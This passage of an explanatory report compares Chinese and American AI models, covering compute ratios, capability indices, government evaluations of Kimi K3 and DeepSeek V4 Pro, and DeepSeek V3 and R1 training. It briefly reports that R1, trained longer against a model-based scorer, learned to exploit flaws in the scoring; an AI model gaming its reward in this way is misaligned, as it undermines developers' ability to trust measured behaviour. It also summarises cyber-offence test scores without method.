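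The compute gap between a US and a Chinese company can also be larger than the gap between the two countries. Epoch AI notes that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Comparing Anthropic with only one of those two would give a conversion an even larger starting ratio, and comparing it with a richer Chinese company, such as Alibaba or ByteDance, would probably give a smaller one.

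Growth rates matter less, but they tend to make the published lags too long. Most of the implied rates are well below 12-fold a year, and several are close to the growth of compute alone. Treating a compute gap as the time needed to build more data centres leaves out the improvement in methods during that time. If algorithmic progress is tenfold a year, which is Epoch AI's best guess, even Alexander's tenfold compute ratio would correspond to a lag of less than eight months.

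The estimates also differ in the kind of lag they measure and the policies they assume. Anthropic's 12 to 24 months is the time China would need to reach a new American model under much stricter controls, while the AI Futures Project assumes that enforcement stays weak. Lag can be measured as the time since the US was at China's current level or as the time China will need to reach the current US level. One measure can be double the other even when the facts are agreed, as in the mid-2026 estimates cited earlier.

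## How the actual lag is measured

Since 2023, the best Chinese models have trailed the best American ones on benchmarks by an average of seven months, less than most estimates based on computing power. Estimates for a single model can vary widely. When the Chinese start-up Moonshot released its model Kimi K3 in July 2026, analysts put its lag at anything from a few weeks to six months. They disagreed mainly because they used different benchmarks and different rules for turning scores into dates.

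### Putting many tests on one scale

Average benchmark scores are hard to compare over time because evaluators replace tests that have become too easy, and few models have been run on every test. A model that scores 60% on a hard test may be better than one that scores 90% on an easy test.

Item response theory, a method from educational testing, estimates every model's ability and every question's difficulty. It estimates them together because a model's ability is judged by how hard the questions it solves are, and a question's difficulty depends on which models can solve it. A computer searches for the values that best fit all the results, even if some models skipped some tests.

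The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing centre, uses the simplest version, in which a model with ability θ has a 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)) chance of succeeding at a task with difficulty δ. A model succeeds 50% of the time when its ability equals the task's difficulty, 73% when its ability is one unit higher, and 88% when it is two units higher.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses scores on whole benchmarks instead of single tasks. Epoch AI assigns each benchmark a difficulty and a slope, which describes how sharply scores rise with a model's ability. It fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 points and GPT-5 at 150. Kimi K3 scores 157.3, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, the highest-scoring model up to August 2026, scores 162.5.

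Both methods reduce a model's abilities to one number. A model that is excellent at mathematics and poor at hacking gets a score somewhere in between, so its measured lag falls between its lag in mathematics and its lag in hacking.

### Turning a score into a date

An analyst measures the backward-looking lag by counting back from a Chinese model's release to the date when American models passed its score. Scores rise in jumps as new models come out, so there is rarely an exact match. Kimi K3, released on July 16, 2026, scores between two OpenAI models, GPT-5.3 Codex from February 5 (156.2 points) and GPT-5.4 Pro from March 5 (158.6). Its lag is 5.3 months behind the weaker model and 4.4 months behind the stronger one.

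The alternative is to draw a straight line through the American models that set a record when they came out. Epoch AI's line reaches 157.3 points around February 10, which gives a lag of 5.1 months.

A trend line depends less on when any single model was released, but it doesn't show real pauses in progress. In early October 2025 the line had already passed 152 points, while the best American model, GPT-5 Pro, scored 150.3. The trend line therefore gives a Chinese model with 151 points a longer lag than a comparison with actual American models does. The table applies both methods to Epoch AI's scores as of September 1, 2026.

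| Chinese model | Release in 2026 | ECI | Lag in months, nearest US models | Lag in months, US trend line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | January 27 | 148.2 | 5.7–7.6 | 7.3 |
| Kimi K2.6 | April 20 | 151.0 | 5.0–6.4 | 7.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 24 | 149.2 | 8.5–10.4 | 9.2 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | May 19 | 153.6 | 5.2–6.0 | 6.4 |
| Kimi K3 | July 16 | 157.3 | 4.4–5.3 | 5.1 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | August 2 | 156.4 | 4.9–5.8 | 6.5 |
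| DeepSeek V4 Pro, August version | August 13 | 155.2 | 6.2–8.0 | 7.9 |

### The average of seven months

For its best-known figure, Epoch AI repeated the comparison for every day from 2023 to December 2025. It took the best Chinese model available each day and calculated how long it had been since the best American model was no better than that, treating scores within one point as equal. The lag averaged seven months and ranged from 4 to 14 months. It peaked just before May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed the then 14-month-old GPT-4.

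With this method, the lag grows by a day every day until a better Chinese model appears. Kimi K3 was 4.4 months behind on the day it came out. At the end of August it was still the best Chinese model in Epoch AI's data, and the lag had grown to 5.9 months. A daily average is therefore longer than the lags analysts calculate on release days.

A newer comparison by Epoch AI, covering January to May 2026, measures how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. Nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight and the best American ones are closed, so the result is a fair approximation of the gap between the countries. The average lag was four months if an open model counted as having caught up when the closed model's lead was not statistically significant, and six months if the open model had to score higher.

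### The US government's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro

The most widely cited official estimate of the lag is about eight months. CAISI (2026) published it on May 1, a week after DeepSeek released V4 Pro. DeepSeek's own results had put the model level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. In CAISI's tests, V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which was more than eight months old.

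CAISI reported results on nine benchmarks in five domains. The lag itself comes from a larger fit, with 16 benchmarks and 35 models.

| Benchmark | What it tests | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking challenges | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| PortBench | Rewriting programs in another language | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private set | Abstract puzzles | 79% | 63% | 46% |
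| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing faults in real software | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| FrontierScience | Olympiad and doctoral-level science | 79% | 72% | 74% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| Three mathematics contests | Competition problems | 96–100% | 92–95% | 96–97% |

DeepSeek V4 Pro matched or beat Opus 4.6 in mathematics and on FrontierScience, and came close on GPQA-Diamond and SWE-Bench Verified. Its large deficits are all on the three benchmarks in the table's first three rows. Those three carry half the total weight of the nine, because CAISI weights each domain equally and hacking and abstract puzzles have only one benchmark each.

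CAISI's result is easy to attack. PortBench and the ARC-AGI-2 set are not public, so DeepSeek cannot check its scores on them. CAISI built both PortBench and the hacking benchmark, and estimated DeepSeek's hacking score from only some of the tasks. CAISI is also part of a government that wants American models to stay ahead. The blogger gleech, who is otherwise sceptical of Chinese benchmark results, wrote that an earlier American evaluation of DeepSeek "had a bone to pick", although its conclusion was probably right.

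CAISI's report addresses some of this. CAISI committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it did not pick the ones on which DeepSeek did badly. It also reproduced DeepSeek's own result on GPQA-Diamond to rule out errors in how it ran the model. Private tests have the advantage that developers cannot train on them.

The best support for the eight-month figure comes from Epoch AI's index, which uses a different mix of benchmarks and puts DeepSeek's V4 Pro 8.5 to 10.4 months behind the US frontier. But Kimi K2.6, which came out four days earlier, scores almost two points higher on the same index, with a lag of 5.0 to 6.4 months. Eight months is a reasonable figure for V4 Pro, but it was probably too high for China as a whole in spring 2026.

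### Kimi K3 and the claim that China had caught up

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, more than any earlier open-weight model. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* counts how often Kimi K3 beat US models on the 35 benchmarks for which Moonshot published results. It beat Claude Opus 4.8, released seven weeks earlier, on 30 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol, released one week earlier, on 19. It beat Claude Fable 5 on only 12.

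Some commentators concluded that China had drawn level with the US. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* relied on rankings from Arena, where users vote on which of two answers they prefer. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, published a report titled "China has caught up in frontier AI". He argued that the usual lag of six to eight months had shrunk to something like weeks, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*.

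One measure, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, supports a lag of weeks. Kimi K3 ranked third on it, behind Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and the American models with the nearest scores on either side were 1.2 and 1.6 months older. The trend lines for the two countries were 2.9 months apart. But agent tasks and short programming problems make up 58% of the index. Developers can train models specifically for such tasks more easily than for most others, and the index does not adjust for how hard each benchmark is.

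The same essay calculated a preliminary ECI of 155.5 for Kimi K3 and estimated a lag of 4.4 to 5.3 months using the nearest models, or 6.1 months using the trend lines. Epoch AI later scored the model almost two points higher, but the range based on the nearest models stayed the same because Kimi K3 still fell between the same two OpenAI models. Epoch AI's 90% interval for the score runs from 154.7 to 159.7. On the American trend line, those limits correspond to lags of about seven months and three months.

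The range is even wider for single subjects. Kimi K3 came first in Arena's ranking for building web pages, so it had no lag there. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, it scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old. In *On Kimi K3*, the newsletter writer thezvi weighed the benchmarks against early users' reports and concluded that the model was at least four months behind overall, and most likely six.

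The essay's forward-looking estimates are longer, at about 9 to 11 months. They are for how long China would take to match Mythos Preview, which has an estimated ECI of 161 and which Anthropic released to selected organisations on April 7, 2026. Moonshot would reach that score in late December 2026 if it kept to its own trend, and the Chinese frontier as a whole would reach it in March 2027.

However, the essay counts those months from the release of Mythos Preview in April, and Kimi K3 came out in July. Counted from July 16, the wait is only about five to eight months. The forward-looking lag on that day was therefore somewhat longer than the backward-looking one, but not twice as long, so the two figures are weaker evidence that China was falling behind than they first appear.

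### Hacking, science and mathematics

A single lag in months for "AI" averages over abilities that differ widely. The clearest example is a joint British and American test, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which gave Kimi K3 41 known flaws in the software that runs web code in Google's Chrome browser and measured how far it got in exploiting them. Kimi K3 scored 32%. The leading American models averaged 76%, as The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports. The American models gained full control of the target in an average of 20 of the 41 tasks, and Kimi K3 in none.

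In a second test, models tried to complete a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and finished the attack in one of ten attempts. The best American models reached step 28.5 on average, and the two most reliable finished six and seven times out of ten. The testers had switched off the safeguards that normally stop American models from helping with attacks, so ordinary users would not have seen as large a gap.

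The joint assessment does not convert these results into months. Its overall estimate of Kimi K3's hacking ability is imprecise because it is based only on the 41 browser flaws. Duncan reports in *As China advances in AI, Trump faces a new test* that earlier British research found a Chinese model released in June 2026 to be about as good at hacking as American models from four to seven months before. A year earlier, the lag had been six to ten months.

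Hacking may be a special case, since American companies block hacking requests and a model trained on their models' outputs would have few examples to learn from. But CAISI found a similar pattern in late 2025, when it tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking. The model scored 89% on MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge exam, against 90% for GPT-5, and it was slightly ahead on one mathematics contest. On Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, it scored 40%, against 74% for GPT-5.

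Near-equal scores in science and mathematics can also result from tests that have become too easy. Scores cannot exceed 100%, so a test cannot measure the full lead of a model that is already close to that limit. On GPQA-Diamond, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 90%, only six points below GPT-5.5's 96%, but it made two and a half times as many mistakes.

### Tuning to public tests

Tuning models to well-known benchmarks shortens the measured lag if Chinese developers do more of it than American ones.

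Gleech tested this by comparing results on two editions of the AIME, an American mathematics contest for school students. The 2025 edition was no harder for humans than the 2024 one, but the 2024 questions could have been in the training data of many of the models. Chinese models scored 21% lower on the newer edition and Western models 10% lower. This difference is weak evidence at best, because it would arise by chance about one time in eleven, and of two other groups that ran the same tests, one found a smaller difference and the other almost none.

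Epoch AI also reports that open-weight models tend to do worse than closed ones on private benchmarks. DeepSeek V4 Pro fits this pattern. It appeared two months behind on the mostly public tests DeepSeek chose, and eight months behind on the tests CAISI chose. Gleech guessed that the true lag in late 2025 was about 12 months, when people often said it was three.

### Tokens and cost

A reasoning model's score depends partly on how many tokens the evaluator lets it use. Moonshot ran all its published tests of Kimi K3 at the highest effort setting. Thezvi notes that at this setting Kimi K3 usually uses many more tokens than Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol do in similar tests. On Artificial Analysis's tests, Kimi K3 cost an average of $0.95 per task, compared with $1.06 for GPT-5.6 Sol and $2.75 for Fable 5.

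CAISI limits this problem by giving every model the same token budget on tasks that require many steps. It also compared the cost of DeepSeek V4 Pro with that of GPT-5.4 mini, the only American model similar to it in both ability and price, and found V4 Pro cheaper on five of seven benchmarks. GPT-5.4 mini had come out about five weeks before V4 Pro and scored slightly lower in CAISI's overall ranking, although the margins of error overlap. Among models of that price, then, China was hardly behind. The eight-month lag is measured against the best model available at any price, which is the relevant comparison for dangerous capabilities but not for most customers.

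### Hidden models and release dates

Public benchmarks cover only models that outsiders can test. Anthropic's staff gained access to a version of Mythos Preview on February 24, 2026, six weeks before its limited release. The public got the related Fable 5 only on June 9. Epoch AI says its estimates of the lag may be too low, partly because of unreleased models.

Hidden models often affect a backward-looking lag less than they seem to. Kimi K3 scored well below Mythos Preview, so adding Mythos Preview to the comparison does not change the date when American models passed Kimi K3's level. Hidden models matter more for the forward-looking lag, because they raise the level that Chinese models have to reach.

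The choice of date, however, can change the measured lag by months. OpenAI announced its o3 model on December 20, 2024, and released it on April 16, 2025. In January 2026, Kimi K2.5 became the first Chinese model to score higher than o3 on the ECI. That was 9.4 months after o3's release but 13.2 months after its announcement, although OpenAI may have improved the model in between. Developers in both countries also finish their models before releasing them. If Chinese developers test for less time than American developers do, release dates make the lag look shorter than it is.

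### Why months are an unstable unit

The faster the leader improves, the fewer months a given gap in capability represents. Open-weight models trailed closed ones by an average of 8 ECI points in the first five months of 2026. That gap equals 7 months of progress at the current rate of 14 points a year, but would have equaled 16 months at the rate of 6 points a year before reasoning models.

A comparison in months can be misleading because the lag can shrink while the gap in capability grows. In June 2024, Alibaba's Qwen2-72B scored 3.5 points less than GPT-4o, the best American model at the time. In July 2026, Kimi K3 trailed Fable 5 by 5.2 points. But Kimi K3 was only about five months behind, whereas Qwen2-72B had not quite reached the score of the original GPT-4, which was then almost 15 months old.

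The lag was long in 2024 largely because the top score had barely risen. Claude 3 Opus took the record from GPT-4 after almost a year, but scored only 0.3 points higher. When the top score rises that slowly, a small difference in score can add many months to the measured lag. Qwen2-72B scored 0.9 points below GPT-4, so under Epoch AI's rule that scores within one point are equal, its lag drops from 15 months to about 3.

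When progress speeds up, each month of lag represents a larger gap in capability. Thezvi accepts that the lag has shrunk but adds that "the months are denser now". A five-month lead in 2026 represents about as much progress on the ECI as a year-long lead did before reasoning models.

### Estimates from autumn 2026

Several recent reports describe the gap as a percentage instead. Bloomberg Intelligence, the financial news company's research arm, compares the scores of each country's best models. The gap it measured averaged 10–15% over the year to mid-2026 and was 9% in May and 6% in June, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). It fell to about 3% after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September, according to *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) in the state-owned newspaper China Daily.

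Converting a percentage gap into months requires knowing how fast the leader's score is rising. If the best score on a ranking rises by 1% a month, a 3% gap is three months. If the test is nearly saturated and the best score rises by 0.3% a month, the same gap is ten months. Stanford University's AI Index put the gap at only 2.7% in March 2026, when Chinese models were still five months or more behind on the ECI.

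China Daily also quotes Zhang Yaqin, the founding dean of an AI institute at Tsinghua University, who puts the lag since DeepSeek's breakthrough at two to three months. Ahmed estimates up to nine months. Neither figure comes with a published calculation, so both are weaker evidence than the scores up to August.

The lag may have grown since then. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) reported on November 26 that new American restrictions were delaying major Chinese releases, including Z.ai's GLM-5.5. Moonshot expects its usual six months between major models to become 12 or more if it loses all access to computing abroad, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Longer intervals raise the measured lag even if each new model is as close to the frontier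 as the last. A developer that is five months behind on each release day is eight months behind on average if it releases every six months, and 11 months behind if it releases every 12. Other Chinese developers would fill some of those gaps, so the effect on the country's lag would be smaller.

### How the measurements compare with the formula

If effective compute grows 12-fold a year, as in the example, and methods are shared, the formula gives lags of 8 to 13 months for compute ratios of 5 to 16. The observed average lag of seven months is just below that range, and Kimi K3's lag of five months is well below it. At the same growth rate, a seven-month lag corresponds to a compute ratio of only 4.3, and a five-month lag to a ratio of 2.8.

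Comparing Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking with GPT-5 gives a more direct check of the formula. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2 Thinking took 4.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10²⁵, a ratio of 16, though it labels the GPT-5 figure speculative. Kimi K2 Thinking was about seven months behind the US frontier at its release in November 2025, roughly half the 13 months that the formula predicts. If distillation made Moonshot's compute three times as effective, the prediction would fall to eight months. Algorithmic progress of about 28-fold a year, instead of the threefold that the formula assumes, would also explain the difference.

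The check also depends on choosing the right American model. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train Grok 4, 119 times as much compute as was used for Kimi K2 Thinking. The formula would convert that ratio into a lag of 23 months, but Grok 4 scored less than one point higher than Kimi K2 Thinking.

Much of the mismatch disappears when the gap is measured in ECI points instead of months. The formula's threefold rate of algorithmic progress comes from data that end in 2023, before reasoning models. The ECI frontier was then rising by 6 points a year, so a year's 12-fold growth in effective compute was worth about 6 points and a tenfold compute ratio about 5.6. Kimi K3 trailed by 5.2 points, and open-weight models trailed by an average of 8 earlier in 2026. By this rough measure, Chinese models were about as far behind as a tenfold compute gap would suggest, or further.

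At the current pace of 14 points a year, a gap of 5.6 points takes less than five months to cross, which is close to Kimi K3's measured lag. The lag could therefore be short mostly because the American frontier was moving fast. Chinese developers had to adopt reasoning methods quickly to keep the gap from widening, but they did not have to be unusually efficient.

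## What DeepSeek V3 and R1 were trained with, and how well they performed

OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish how much compute they use to train their models. DeepSeek published this figure for V3, released on December 26, 2024, and later for R1, the reasoning model built on V3 and released on January 20, 2025. V3 took about an eleventh as much compute to train as Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and scored higher. On Epoch AI's capability index, V3 was two to six months behind the American frontier and R1 was one to four months behind, depending on which American model they are compared with.

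### The training runs and their price

DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, a weakened version of the H100 that Nvidia could sell to China until October 2023. The run took 2.788 million GPU-hours, or about 57 days with every chip running nonstop. Pre-training on 14.8 trillion tokens took 2.664 million of those hours, extending the length of text the model could handle took 119,000, and the final training stages took 5,000. Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models* quotes DeepSeek's pre-training rate of 180,000 GPU-hours, or 3.7 days, per trillion tokens.

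The $5.576 million cost often quoted for V3 is 2.788 million GPU hours multiplied by an assumed rent of $2 an hour. DeepSeek used its own cluster, so it did not actually pay this rent. The figure leaves out salaries, data and, as DeepSeek pointed out, all earlier research and experiments. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai spent between 10% and 23% of their research and training compute budgets on final training runs. If DeepSeek's share was similar, the total compute cost of developing V3 was $25 million to $58 million.

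Training V3 took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. This figure assumes about six FLOP per token for each parameter in use, with 37 billion parameters in use at a time and 14.8 trillion training tokens. Epoch AI estimates 3.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and rates that estimate "confident".

Training R1 added 5% to V3's total cost. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) lists 147,000 H800-hours, or $294,000 at the same rental price. An experimental model called R1-Zero took 101,000 of those hours, R1 itself took 41,000, and creating training examples took 5,000. DeepSeek trained both models on 512 H800s, R1-Zero for about 198 hours and R1 for about 80. The $294,000 excludes earlier trials of the method on a smaller model, which used older A100 chips. DeepSeek disclosed the cost only in September 2025, when the paper appeared in the journal *Nature*.

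Epoch AI estimates that training R1, including V3, took 4.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Subtracting V3's training leaves 0.6 × 10²⁴ for the added training, which is probably too high. In the 147,000 GPU-hours the added training took, H800s could perform only about 0.5 × 10²⁴ operations even at their full theoretical 16-bit speed, and about 0.2 × 10²⁴ at the speed DeepSeek achieved with V3.

### How V3 saved compute and memory

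Mixture of experts accounts for most of the saving. In an ordinary "dense" model, every parameter takes part in processing every token. In most of V3's layers, a router picks eight of 256 small sub-networks, called experts, for each token, and one further expert always runs. V3 therefore has 671 billion parameters to store what it learns, but processing each token takes only as much compute as in a dense model with 37 billion. If the router sends most tokens to a few experts, the others learn little and the chips that hold them sit idle. DeepSeek prevented this by adjusting the router after each training step so that overloaded experts were slightly less likely to be picked.

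Multi-head latent attention mainly saves memory. When a language model writes a new token, it needs stored information about all the earlier ones. With standard attention, a model of V3's dimensions would store 32,768 numbers per token in each layer. V3 compresses them into 576. Long answers therefore take fewer computing resources to produce, which helped with R1, because its training required millions of them. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* counts multi-head latent attention among three techniques that made V3 the best open pretrained model of its time.

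DeepSeek also did most of the arithmetic in V3's training with 8-bit numbers, when 16 bits were still the norm. An H800 can process 8-bit numbers twice as fast as 16-bit ones, and they take half the memory. But 8 bits allow only 256 different values, so rounding errors can build up and ruin a training run. To limit these errors, DeepSeek gave each small block of numbers its own scale, added up results at higher precision and kept the most sensitive parts of the model at 16 or 32 bits. In trials on smaller models, the prediction error stayed within 0.25% of the error with 16-bit training.

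Slow connections between chips were also a problem, because V3's experts sit on different chips and tokens have to travel between them. DeepSeek restricted each token to experts on at most four machines. It also scheduled the work so that chips could process one batch of data while another was in transit.

### How reinforcement learning produced R1

R1 learned to reason mainly through reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error in which successful attempts become more likely. In *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe starting with the pretrained version of V3 and giving it problems whose answers a program could check, mostly in mathematics, programming, science and logic. The model wrote 16 answers to each question and earned rewards for correct answers and for putting its reasoning and answer in the required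 format.

DeepSeek then compared each answer with the other 15:

score = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are correct, and a correct answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer scores +1.7 and each wrong one −0.6. Training makes the model more likely to write answers like those with positive scores. If only one answer is correct, it scores +3.9, so rare successes on hard questions count for more. The standard method needs a second model, usually of similar size, to predict rewards. Comparing answers within a group avoids the compute and memory that model would use.

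R1-Zero learned this way without any worked examples of reasoning. Over 10,400 training steps, its answers grew longer and it increasingly checked and revised its work. Its score on the 2024 AIME, the school mathematics contest, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. But R1-Zero mixed Chinese and English and did poorly on general requests. For R1, DeepSeek therefore started with a few thousand readable examples, applied reinforcement learning, trained the model on about 800,000 further examples and finished with a second round of reinforcement learning.

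Reinforcement learning works best where answers are quick and easy to check. Testing a change to real software takes time, so DeepSeek did little reinforcement learning on software engineering tasks. R1 scored 49% on SWE-Bench Verified, a software engineering benchmark, up from 42% for V3. On AIME, a math competition, the score doubled from 39% for V3 to 80% for R1. For tasks such as writing, DeepSeek used another model to score R1's answers, but only in the last 400 training steps, because longer training led R1 to exploit flaws in the scoring.

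### Which comparisons of training compute are fair

| Model | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of V3 | ECI | Basis for the compute figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | December 2024 | 3.4 × 10²⁴ | 1 | 133.1 | Developer's account |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 11 | 129.0 | Developer's account |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 6 | 126.2 | Epoch AI, "likely" |
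| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 2.7 × 10²⁵ | 8 | 130.0 | Epoch AI, "speculative" |

Llama 3.1 405B is the most reliable comparison for V3, because Meta also published its training details. Josephson gives 30.84 million H100-hours for Llama, 11 times V3's total. The two models came out five months apart and trained on similar amounts of text, 15.6 trillion tokens for Llama and 14.8 trillion for V3. Nearly all of the gap in compute comes from Llama being a dense model, which uses all 405 billion parameters for every token, 11 times as many as V3 uses.

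GPU-hours can mislead if the chips differ. An hour on an H800 usually gets less done in a large training run than an hour on an H100, because the H800's links are slower. The difference hardly mattered here, since dividing total FLOP by total hours gives about 340 trillion operations per second per chip for both DeepSeek's run and Meta's. V3 took fewer GPU-hours because it needed fewer operations.

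Meta and DeepSeek got similar speeds from each chip, but the results aren't equivalent because the companies used different numerical precision. Meta trained mainly with 16-bit numbers, and 340 trillion operations per second is about 35% of the H100's theoretical 16-bit speed. The same rate is only about 17% of the H800's theoretical 8-bit speed. DeepSeek's faster 8-bit arithmetic probably made up for the speed it lost to slower links and traffic between experts. A FLOP count also counts 8-bit and 16-bit operations equally, while the score in the US export rules counts an 8-bit operation as half a 16-bit one. Weighted that way, Llama took up to 22 times as much compute as V3.

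But Llama was easy to beat on efficiency. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) explains that Meta chose a dense design over mixture of experts to keep training stable. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released a month before Llama 3.1, scores a point higher on the ECI and probably took less compute to train. The factor of 11 therefore overstates DeepSeek's advantage over the most efficient American developers. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress likely spurs more spending on compute not less* calls V3's efficiency impressive but not highly unusual, given the long-run trend.

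GPT-4 is a poor comparison for V3 because it was 21 months older, so DeepSeek could use methods developed since then. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is closer to V3 in age and ability, but Epoch AI inferred Sonnet's compute from benchmark scores, so this comparison is partly circular.

The best comparison for R1 is Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a reasoning model that Anthropic released five weeks later. Epoch AI estimates that Claude 3.7 Sonnet took 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, about eight times as much as R1. It scores two points higher. The notably inefficient Grok 3 took nearly 90 times as much compute as R1 and scores slightly lower.

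V3 may also have benefited from compute that DeepSeek did not pay for. DeepSeek acknowledges that some web pages in V3's training data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, but says it did not add such text deliberately. Nobody has measured how much the text helped.

### DeepSeek's total stock of chips

DeepSeek used 2,048 chips for V3, probably a small part of what it had. Heise's *DeepSeek* reported in early 2025 that the company was said to have access to 60,000 GPUs. The research firm SemiAnalysis made this estimate and broke it down by GPU type. The table converts its numbers into H100-equivalents using each chip's theoretical 16-bit speed.

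| Chip | Estimated number | H100-equivalents | Status under US export rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 10,000 | 3,200 | Unrestricted until October 2022 |
| H800 | 10,000 | 10,000 | Unrestricted until October 2023 |
| H100 | 10,000 | 10,000 | Restricted since October 2022 |
| H20 | 30,000 | 4,500 | Unrestricted until April 2025 |

The total is about 28,000 H100-equivalents, less than half the number of chips. High-Flyer, the hedge fund that founded DeepSeek, bought its A100s in 2021, before any controls. The H800s were bought legally before the rules tightened in October 2023. These two types supply nearly half the estimated computing power. The H20s were also legal at the time, so only the H100s would have needed a licence.

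DeepSeek's own papers support only part of SemiAnalysis's estimate. *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* (2024) describes a cluster of 10,000 A100s, and the V3 paper confirms 2,048 H800s. SemiAnalysis did not publish evidence that would let outsiders check the rest, of which the H100s are the most disputed part. The total also includes H20s that were still on order. SemiAnalysis says that DeepSeek shared the chips with High-Flyer, which used some for trading, and that they were spread over several sites.

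If the estimate is roughly right, V3's final run used about 1% of what the fleet could do in a year. In theory, the 20,000 H800s and H100s could have supplied in about 64 days as many GPU-hours as Llama's training used. DeepSeek would have had to gather them in one place and stop using them for anything else, so this is an upper limit on what it could have done. Still, the size of the V3 run is weak evidence of how much compute the company had available.

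### Benchmark results

DeepSeek compared its models with GPT-4o from May 2024, the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the December 2024 version of o1.

| Benchmark | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | DeepSeek V3 | o1 | DeepSeek R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 87% | 88% | 89% | 92% | 91% |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 50% | 65% | 59% | 76% | 72% |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 38% | 28% | 25% | 47% | 30% |
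| SWE-Bench Verified (faults in real software) | 39% | 51% | 42% | 49% | 49% |
| Aider-Polyglot (editing code in several languages) | 16% | 45% | 50% | 62% | 53% |
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 9% | 16% | 39% | 79% | 80% |

V3 beat GPT-4o on all of these except SimpleQA. It was well ahead of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in mathematics but behind it in science and on real software tasks.

*DeepSeek-R1* reports scores for both R1 and o1 on ten benchmarks, and each model leads on five. R1's leads are all under three points, while o1's two largest are 8 points on Aider-Polyglot and 17 on SimpleQA. R1 had therefore caught up with o1 in mathematics and contest programming, but o1 still answered more factual questions correctly. DeepSeek took o1's scores from OpenAI's reports because it had trouble accessing o1 from China, so the two companies may have tested under different conditions. DeepSeek filtered its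 training data to remove text that overlapped with test questions, but concedes that this would not catch paraphrases.

On January 24, 2025, R1 shared first place with o1 and a Google model on Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by users' votes. This ranking was adjusted for the length and formatting of answers.

### How far behind V3 and R1 were

The backward-looking lag depends heavily on which American model is used for comparison. The table uses Epoch AI's scores from before it changed the index's statistical method in November 2026.

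| DeepSeek model | American model | American model's ECI | Months between releases | Which scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V3 (133.1) | GPT-4o, May 2024 | 128.8 | 7.5 | V3 |
| V3 (133.1) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June 2024 | 130.0 | 6.2 | V3 |
| V3 (133.1) | o1-preview, September 2024 | 135.8 | 3.4 | o1-preview |
| V3 (133.1) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October 2024 | 134.3 | 2.1 | Claude |
| R1 (139.7) | o1-preview, September 2024 | 135.8 | 4.3 | R1 |
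| R1 (139.7) | o1, December 2024 | 142.7 | 1.1 | o1 |

V3 lagged the US frontier by 3.4 to 6.2 months. The best American model in June 2024 scored below V3's level, and o1-preview scored above it in September. Counting from GPT-4o's release gives a lag of 7.5 months, which is too long because V3 scored 4.3 points higher than GPT-4o. Comparisons with "Claude 3.5 Sonnet" are ambiguous because Anthropic used the name for two models, one that scored lower than V3 and one that scored higher.

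V3's lag is shorter if reasoning models are excluded. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro scored just below V3 in September 2024, and the second version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored above V3 in October, so the lag was 2.1 to 3.1 months. A straight line through the record-setting American models without reasoning gives 2.5 months. This comparison better tests DeepSeek's pre-training, since V3 does not reason at length before answering. The longer lag, which includes reasoning models, better measures how far V3 was behind the best available model.

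R1 lagged the US frontier by 1.1 to 4.3 months. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* favors trend lines over comparisons with the nearest models, because each nearest model biases the result in one direction. A trend line through the record-setting American reasoning models puts R1's lag at 2.2 months, but only two of those models came out before R1, so the line depends mostly on later progress.

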